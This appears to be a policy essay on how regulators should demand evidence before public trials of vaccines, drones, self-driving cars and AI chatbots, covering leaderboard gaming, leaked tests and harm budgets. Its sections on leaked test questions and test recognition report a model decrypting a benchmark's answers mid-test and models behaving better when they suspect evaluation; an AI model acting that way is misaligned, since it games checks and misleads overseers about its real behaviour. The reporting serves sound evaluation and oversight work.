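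In January 2018 the medical journal BMJ alleged that Oxford researchers had left the macaque result for the tuberculosis vaccine MVA85A out of documents they sent to South African authorities when seeking approval. Masterson's *Investigation raises multiple questions over ethics of TB trial involving 2800 babies* adds that parents received a leaflet describing the vaccine as safe and effective in animals. An independent review of all the animal evidence, *Effects of MVA85A vaccine on tuberculosis challenge in animals* (Kashangura, Sena and colleagues, 2015), had already found eight studies of 192 animals and no good evidence that the booster helped.

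The researchers reject the charge. In *Effects of MVA85A vaccine on tuberculosis challenge in animals*, McShane, Hatherill and colleagues (2016) say that regulators and ethics boards had considered all the existing data, published and unpublished, and that 11 earlier human trials had given good reason to go ahead. Oxford investigated three times and found no wrongdoing. McKendrick's *Statement from Oxford University* reports that the 2016 panel saw no evidence that anyone had withheld animal data from regulators, and thought that not proceeding would probably have been unethical.

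Porton Down's scientists had a different objection. Williams, Sharpe and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Response to* that the macaque study was exploratory. It was an attempt to develop a new way of infecting the animals, they said, and was never meant to test whether the vaccine was ready for people. Carroll added in *Miles W Carroll replies to Deborah Cohen* that both vaccinated groups had significantly less lung disease than unvaccinated monkeys, and that no measurement showed that disease progressed faster in those given the booster.

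Oxford's panels saw documents and interviewed witnesses, but the university convened them to judge its own professor. The BMJ was independent but could not get the study's protocol from either institution. A full account of the macaque results might not have stopped the trial, because the macaque study was small and there was a lot of human data. The vaccine does not seem to have harmed the infants. Seven died in the vaccine group and four in the placebo group, from causes such as malnutrition, gastroenteritis and drowning. McShane, Hill and colleagues report in *Re* that the difference was not significant.

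Registering a dated public protocol would have shown whether the scientists planned to test the vaccine or the method of infection, and nobody could have changed the description after seeing which monkeys died. Medical Xpress' *Investigation raises concerns over poor quality, lack of regulation* (2018) notes that animal research had no equivalent of the registries for clinical trials. The 2015 reviewers, whose own review came six years after this trial started, also want an independent review of the animal data before a trial begins.

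### Pressure on Amazon's test staff

Records are of little use if the people who keep them are afraid to write down bad results. In April 2022 Bloomberg reported that Amazon's delivery drones had crashed five times in four months at the company's test site in Oregon. A crash in June 2021 started a fire that burned about 25 acres.

Former employees of Amazon's drone project told Bloomberg that managers had put speed ahead of safety. Cheddi Skeete, who had managed part of the project, said that Amazon dismissed him after he raised concerns, including one about resuming flights days after a crash. Another former employee said that the company sometimes ran tests without a full crew. According to a federal report cited by Bloomberg, Amazon had cleared away the wreckage of one drone before FAA investigators could examine it.

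Amazon denied the allegations. It said that nobody had ever been hurt in the tests, that it followed the regulations, and that it had moved the wreckage on instructions from federal accident investigators. It also said that it used a closed site to push its drones to their limits and expected some to crash.

A test programme without crashes may be too gentle, and a regulator that counts every crash against a programme will encourage gentle tests. But crashes at a test site are useful only if staff can investigate them properly and stop flying when they are worried.

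The remedy is to protect and sometimes reward staff who report problems. American car-safety law lets NHTSA pay an informant up to 30% of a large penalty. In 2021 it paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer whose information about faulty engines led to penalties against Hyundai and Kia. An award that large can make up for a lost career, but one case is not evidence of how many other engineers kept quiet.

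California has protected some safety staff at large AI developers since January 2026, but mainly when they report catastrophic dangers. An employee who reported concerns that a chatbot gave careless advice about medicines might not be protected.

### Choosing the best of many entries

A developer can also mislead by reporting one true result and leaving out the rest. Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of language models, asks users to vote for the better of two anonymous answers and turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings. For some time, it let companies enter unreleased models privately and decide afterwards which scores to publish.

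In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released its Llama 4 models. Singh's team also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with several models from other companies in between.

A developer that enters many times can raise its best score through luck alone. Suppose 27 entries are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 10 points either way (one standard deviation). The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average.

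The ranking's operators replied that the paper contained errors and that every developer could submit several versions. They likened its simulation to a complaint that a basketball league's best shooter beats the league average. They were right that picking a better model is ordinary product development. If a company tries 27 versions and releases the best, its customers benefit. Only the part of the score that came from luck is misleading, and that part shrinks as users vote on the released model. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, so they also had an interest in the ranking.

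A leaderboard score is useful to the public only if the company releases the version that earned it. In April 2025, Meta advertised second place on the LMArena leaderboard for an experimental Llama 4 model tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena's operators said that Meta had not followed their policy as they intended it, and tightened the rules.

Singh and colleagues wanted a limit on private entries and a ban on withdrawing scores. The operators objected that publishing scores for unreleased models makes no sense because outsiders cannot check them. A regulator can avoid this problem by asking an applicant for a confidential list of every version tested and every result. It can then have someone else test the chosen version once on new cases, which removes any boost the original score got from luck.

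### Leaked test questions

New cases also help when a model has already seen the old ones. This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, and test questions and answers often end up online.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI measured the effect in 2024 by writing roughly 1,200 new school arithmetic problems that matched a well-known public set in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time scored almost the same. A leaked test therefore does not always give a false result, but nobody could tell from the public scores alone which models' results were inflated.

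Training on questions similar to those in a test can raise a model's score more than leaked answers can. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when it was trained on the most Arena data. A regulator could easily mistake this for a general improvement, although part of the gain came from the model being better suited to the test.

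A test set prevents both problems as long as developers cannot see it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had made and kept from the public. The next month Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and there is no evidence that it did. Epoch AI was also preparing a separate set that OpenAI could not see. Still, a developer applying to test a system with the public should never have access to the problems used to evaluate it, even if it paid for them.

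A newer problem is that models with web search can find a test's answers while taking it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had come across leaked answers to nine of 1,266 questions in a test of web research. On two others, the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. This had little effect on its score, but a hidden test set now has to stay out of a model's reach during the test as well as before it.

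### Systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen built about 11 million cars with software that detected laboratory conditions and turned the emission controls up for the test. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University put portable equipment in diesel cars and measured their exhaust on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, though the model had passed its laboratory tests. The company admitted using the software in September 2015.

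More laboratory tests would only have produced more good results. The remedy was to test the cars on the road, with equipment the manufacturer did not control. The European Union began requiring on-road emissions tests for new models in September 2017. In later roadside measurements in European cities, diesels approved under those rules had much lower nitrogen oxide emissions than earlier ones.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive, but a language model can learn to tell a test from real use without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models do this, using 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model they tried, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

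Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Anthropic checked for this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated safety checks, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests, which means its good behaviour had depended partly on the suspicion.

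By 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was interfering with outside evaluations. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a preliminary check by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo found no serious problem, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore declined to give a formal assessment, because it did not think it could learn much without a lot more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that this had made testing before release less reliable.

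Apollo's decision is a good model for a regulator. If a system seems to detect that it is being tested, the regulator should treat a favourable result as missing evidence and require the applicant to supply better evidence.

A medical chatbot could be run in a silent trial on patients' real messages, which would not look like a test. The developer could then start a trial with a small number of users and compare how often doctors find a dangerous answer there and in the earlier tests. Suppose they found none in 1,000 test conversations but five in the first 1,000 with patients. If the true rate were the same in both, there would be only about a 3% chance that all five occurred with patients. The regulator would have good reason to stop the trial and discard the test results, but five patients would already have received dangerous advice unless doctors had checked each answer before sending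 it.

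## How strict should the requirement be?

If a chatbot passes its tests and then gives five patients dangerous advice, the regulator probably asked for too little evidence. But extra requirements also delay systems that could help people, and regulators in different fields have weighed the risk of harm against the delay differently. The table compares an example from each of four fields: driverless tests of light vehicles in California, a first drug trial in the United States, an American waiver to fly a drone beyond its pilot's sight, and a test under Article 60 of the EU's AI Act.

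| | Cars | Medicines | Drones | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | Miles | Participants | Flight hours | Cases or conversations |
| Fixed minimum | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | None | None | None |
| Who produces the evidence | The company | The sponsor | The operator | The company |
| Who checks it | The DMV, from data and a description of the safety case | The FDA, from full safety data, and an ethics board | The FAA, from a written explanation | A national authority, from a plan |
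| Who consents | Passengers, but nobody outside the car | Participants | Nobody on the ground | Participants |
| What stops the trial | The DMV suspends the permit | The FDA orders a hold, or results reach a limit in the protocol | The FAA cancels the waiver | The company cannot reduce a serious risk |

The FDA examines the evidence most thoroughly, although people can refuse to join a drug trial. The DMV sees only a description of much of the evidence for test cars, which pedestrians encounter without being asked. This is partly because a new drug is far more likely to hurt any one participant than a test car is to hurt any one pedestrian. The higher risk justifies some of the extra scrutiny of drugs, but it doesn't justify letting car companies keep their test results to themselves.

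### Fixed minimums

San Francisco's transport authority asked the DMV to set a much higher minimum for cars, of at least 1 million miles under each permit before a company moves to the next stage (SFCTA, 2025). It also asked for limits on rates of collisions, injuries and immobilisations. It calculated that 100 cars driving 25 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 20 days, so a company could go from supervised tests to full deployment in under two months. A company that wanted to operate throughout California could cover that distance by driving the length of the state and back 30 times.

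The best argument for a minimum is that a company cannot get around it by argument. A million miles without an injury crash would also be enough to show a lower injury rate than the human average in Waymo's cities. But SFCTA supports its figure with the example of Cruise, whose cars still had a serious fault after millions of miles of testing, so a million-mile minimum would not have caught it.

The carmakers' main objection is that no single distance suits every system. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024) wrote in comments on an early draft of California's rules that a car for a large, crowded city may need more testing than one that follows a fixed loop in a suburb. That is true, but the DMV could set several minimums.

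Mileage minimums also favour large companies. At 25 miles per car per day, a start-up with five cars would need 400 days to cover 50,000 miles and almost 22 years to cover a million. A company with 100 cars could cover a million in 400 days. Paperwork adds to the advantage, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (2025) called California's reporting requirements "highly burdensome for a developing industry".

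Tying the minimum evidence to the size of the trial would be better than exempting small companies. Five cars put far fewer people at risk than 500 do, so a regulator could let a company start with five on less evidence and ask for more before the fleet grows. Exempting small companies would be unfair to people near their cars, because a start-up's car can hurt a cyclist as badly as Waymo's can.

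### Judging each safety case

Koopman objects to approving cars on mileage alone and would rely on the safety case. The evidence it requires can vary with the system, so the suburban shuttle does not have to meet a standard meant for a city robotaxi.

Finding people who can judge a safety case is difficult. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubted that the DMV could assess safety cases without hiring more specialists. SFCTA, which usually wants stricter rules than carmakers do, shared this doubt, noting that safety cases often run to hundreds of pages and that the DMV's application fees imply little funding for reviewing them.

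SFCTA proposes an independent reviewer whom the DMV would choose and the manufacturer would pay. Having the DMV choose seems right, because a reviewer chosen by the company would have a reason to please it. The DMV can already consult outside experts, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group complained in December 2025 that the DMV had published no criteria for selecting them.

Reviewers also need a standard, because California's rules don't define "unreasonable risk". SFCTA suggested comparing the car with a sober, attentive human driver in the same type of vehicle and the same conditions. For trucks, someone would first have to collect data on human drivers. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group objected that companies must report their trucks' crashes and hard braking even though nobody has established a baseline from human-driven trucks.

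### Self-certification and liability

Other regulators let the company decide when it is ready and rely on the courts to hold it liable if it is wrong. Arizona does roughly this. For nearly a decade, the federal regulator, NHTSA, has invited companies to publish safety self-assessments. According to the law firm Covington, NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them, and manufacturers have tended to submit general descriptions. Even California's DMV, when it proposed requiring safety cases, wrote that the approach "preserves the self-certification model".

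The argument for self-certification is that a company knows its system better than officials do and has a lot to lose if the system hurts someone. A careful company can also start testing without waiting for officials to approve it.

But a lawsuit comes after the injury, and a company cannot lose more than it has. The threat of a $50 million judgment will do little to deter a start-up with $5 million of insurance if delaying public tests would certainly put it out of business.

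Liability also depends on fault. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman describes a driver who runs a red light and hits an automated car that had time to stop but did not. The company can blame the other driver, even though a better car would have avoided the crash. A regulator that asked how the car responds to people who break traffic rules could expose this weakness before public testing.

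### Requiring parity first

The strictest position on evidence is that a car should not drive without a safety driver until its developer has shown it is at least as safe as a human. The bills the Teamsters backed for trucks went further, since no safety record would have let a company remove the human operator. Heavy Duty Trucking quotes Chris Griswold, a union vice president, as saying "we cannot trust these profit-hungry businesses to prioritize safety and good jobs".

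People on the street already face risk from human drivers, and a company testing a product should not add to that risk without asking them. This is a strong argument for requiring the developer to show that a car is as safe as a human driver before it drives on its own. But that requirement is circular, because the developer cannot show how safe the car is on its own until it has driven on its own.

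For deaths, the demand would also stop every company, since even Waymo has not driven far enough to meet it. If California and Arizona had imposed it, Waymo's cars would still have safety drivers, and nobody would have the 271 million driverless miles that now provide the best evidence of fewer injuries.

Parity with human drivers makes more sense as a condition for expanding a driverless trial than for starting one. A regulator could let a small fleet operate without drivers, then require an injury rate no worse than the human one before allowing hundreds of cars. About 800,000 miles without an injury crash would demonstrate parity.

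### The cost of waiting

Delay can also lead to deaths, if automated cars would have prevented crashes. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a way to estimate how many. The model's user chooses when automated cars arrive, how quickly they spread, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The user also chooses how fast driving grows, how much automated cars change the demand for travel, and how much safer ordinary cars become. The model then calculates deaths each year with and without automated cars.

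In simplified form, the deaths in a given year are

*M* × [(1 − *s*) × *H* + *s* × *A*]

where *M* is the total number of miles driven, *s* is the share driven by automated cars, and *H* and *A* are the death rates per mile for human-driven and automated cars.

If automated cars are 10% safer than human drivers and cover 5% of miles, deaths fall by only 0.5%. If they are 90% safer and cover 80% of miles, deaths fall by 72%. Releasing a slightly safer car therefore saves few lives at first. Nearly all of the benefit depends on whether an early release leads sooner to much safer cars that are widely used.

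RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two futures. In one, Americans can buy automated cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver, and by 2035 the cars are about 90% safer. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The early cars save 1.1 million lives by 2070 and the late ones save 580,000, even though the late ones spread faster. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves tried.

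That result is impressive, but it depends on the model's inputs. RAND says that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. The model cannot test that claim, because the user sets the rate of improvement. A company might learn as much from 1,000 well-monitored cars as from a million sold to the public.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, identify a more serious problem for decisions about trials. Kalra and Groves assumed that everyone knows exactly how safe the cars are when they go on sale. In practice, a developer may think its car is 10% safer than a human driver when there is, say, a 30% chance that it is 50% more dangerous. On average, that car would be 8% more dangerous than a human driver. Releasing it would be a gamble, though it could still be worthwhile if somebody would quickly notice that the car was dangerous and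 withdraw it.

RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted method for telling when a self-driving car was safer than a human driver. Since showing even a 20% reduction in deaths would take about 5 billion miles, no regulator could confirm a 10% reduction before release. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause more deaths than waiting would. She thought the requirement should probably fall between releasing cars that are just better than average and waiting until they are nearly perfect.

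When Kalra and Groves published the model, Kalra's husband was president and co-founder of Nuro. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for had influenced the research.

The difference between RAND's two futures is 520,000 lives over a 20-year delay, or an average of 26,000 lives a year. A company should not use that average to object to a requirement that takes it 50 days to meet, because its rivals would keep driving and a short delay for one company need not delay the whole technology. The argument is much stronger against a rule like the Teamsters', which could keep every driverless truck off the road indefinitely.

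### People outside the car

Counting total deaths also leaves out who dies. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) calls the benefits of early release perhaps the strongest argument against delaying automated cars over ethical concerns. But it replies that society might reject even an overall improvement if more cyclists died.

Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple the number of pedestrians killed. American drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022, so that would be about 22,600 deaths. If nobody else died on the roads, total road deaths would still fall by more than 40%, from about 40,000. Passengers would get all the benefit, while pedestrians, who never agreed to the change, would face three times the risk.

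Defenders of early trials can reply that pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, and that we let 18-year-olds drive although they crash more than older people. Koopman answers that young drivers are a small share of traffic and soon improve. A self-driving fleet with the judgement of an 18-year-old could fill a city and not improve until its developer found something to fix.

Koopman therefore wants cars to meet each of several minimum standards. A car should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, should not substantially raise the risk for any identifiable group, and should obey the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to. A company could not make up for endangering pedestrians by protecting its passengers better.

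This standard is fairer but harder to test. Pedestrians account for about a fifth of American road deaths, so showing that a car kills no more of them than human drivers do would take well over a billion miles without a pedestrian death. Before a trial, a regulator would have to rely on other evidence, such as closed-course tests with dummies and records of how much room the car left people during supervised driving.

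### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner accept that a developer will have to decide whether to release a car while still uncertain about its safety. Their "positive trust balance" requires enough evidence to expect that the car will be safe enough. Because some uncertainty remains, the developer takes on stricter duties after release.

Under one proposal, a developer of self-driving cars must first do as much analysis, simulation and road testing as is reasonably practicable, and provide evidence that engineers followed established safety standards. Once the cars are on the road, the developer must look for near misses and other warning signs and fix the causes without waiting for a pattern of crashes. Both steps depend on a safety culture in which staff take bad news seriously.

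They use an imagined test programme to show why testing alone is not enough. The programme includes 10 million miles of road tests and 10 billion simulated miles based on 100 million miles of recorded driving. A situation that arises once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of never appearing in the recordings. If there are 50 such situations, about 18 will be missing, and the cars will meet one of those 18 about once every 5 or 6 million miles, a distance a large fleet covers in days.

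This approach is more honest about uncertainty than claiming that 50,000 miles have proved a car safe, but it is also open to abuse. Koopman and Wagner say that a developer must not release a poor system because later updates will fix it, or use the immaturity of machine learning to excuse neglecting ordinary engineering.

The weakest part is safety culture, because an official cannot measure it and every applicant will claim to have it. A regulator should therefore turn applicants' promises into permit conditions. For example, it could require a company to report every near miss with a pedestrian within a week, and to stop driving at night if the near misses exceed a stated number.

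### Setting a gate by a harm budget

A regulator also has to decide how large the first stage should be. One way is to set a harm budget, which is a limit on the expected harm from that stage. The figures in the example below are invented.

Suppose a medical chatbot has gone through a silent trial of *N* cases, and doctors found no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, the rate of dangerous answers is at most 3/*N*, with 95% confidence. Assume that every dangerous answer would harm the patient. If the regulator will accept *h* expected harms in the next stage, that stage may contain

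*h* × *N* / 3

cases. With 3,000 silent cases and a budget of 0.5, the first live stage is 500 patients. If none of them comes to harm, the clean record grows to 3,500 cases and the next stage can have 583 patients. Each clean stage allows the next to be about a sixth larger, so the trial would not reach 5,000 patients in a single stage until the sixteenth.

Even with a budget of half a harm, the first stage would have a 39% chance of harming somebody if the true rate were at the limit. If it did harm one patient and the regulator let the trial continue, the limit would rise to 4.7/*N* and the next stage would shrink to about 370 patients. Harm can take weeks to appear, so staff should follow up with everyone from one stage before starting the next.

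The table shows the size of the first stage after 3,000 clean silent cases, rounded down.

| Value of a silent case compared with a live one | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 100 patients | 500 | 1,000 |
| Half | 50 | 250 | 500 |
| One-eighth | 12 | 62 | 125 |

A silent case should usually count for less, because it does not show what a patient would do with the answer. How much less is a matter of judgement. In an example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, winter driving was worth roughly one-eighth as much as summer driving as evidence about summer driving. A developer could not make up for a heavy discount just by running more silent cases. In the same example, adding 1,000 winter scenarios to 200 clean summer ones raised confidence only from 84% to about 90%.

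The budget should also be smaller when the harm is worse. One expected rash might be acceptable in a trial of acne treatments. If a dangerous answer could kill a patient, the regulator might set *h* at 0.01, which would allow only 10 patients after 3,000 clean silent cases. A first stage of 500 patients would need 150,000.

Having doctors check the answers would be much quicker. If they caught 95% of the dangerous answers before patients saw them, the stage could be 20 times as large, with 200 patients instead of 10. The developer would first have to show that the doctors catch that many.

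The formula is very cautious when applied to a car. After 50,000 supervised miles without an injury crash, a budget of 0.5 injury crashes would allow about 8,300 driverless miles, even if supervised miles counted in full. California requires 50,000 driverless miles before deployment, which would need a budget of three injury crashes. An average human driver would have about 0.2 over that distance. The formula's figure is so much higher because it is based only on the clean record. A regulator with other good reasons to trust the car could use confidence bootstrapping instead and allow a longer first stage.
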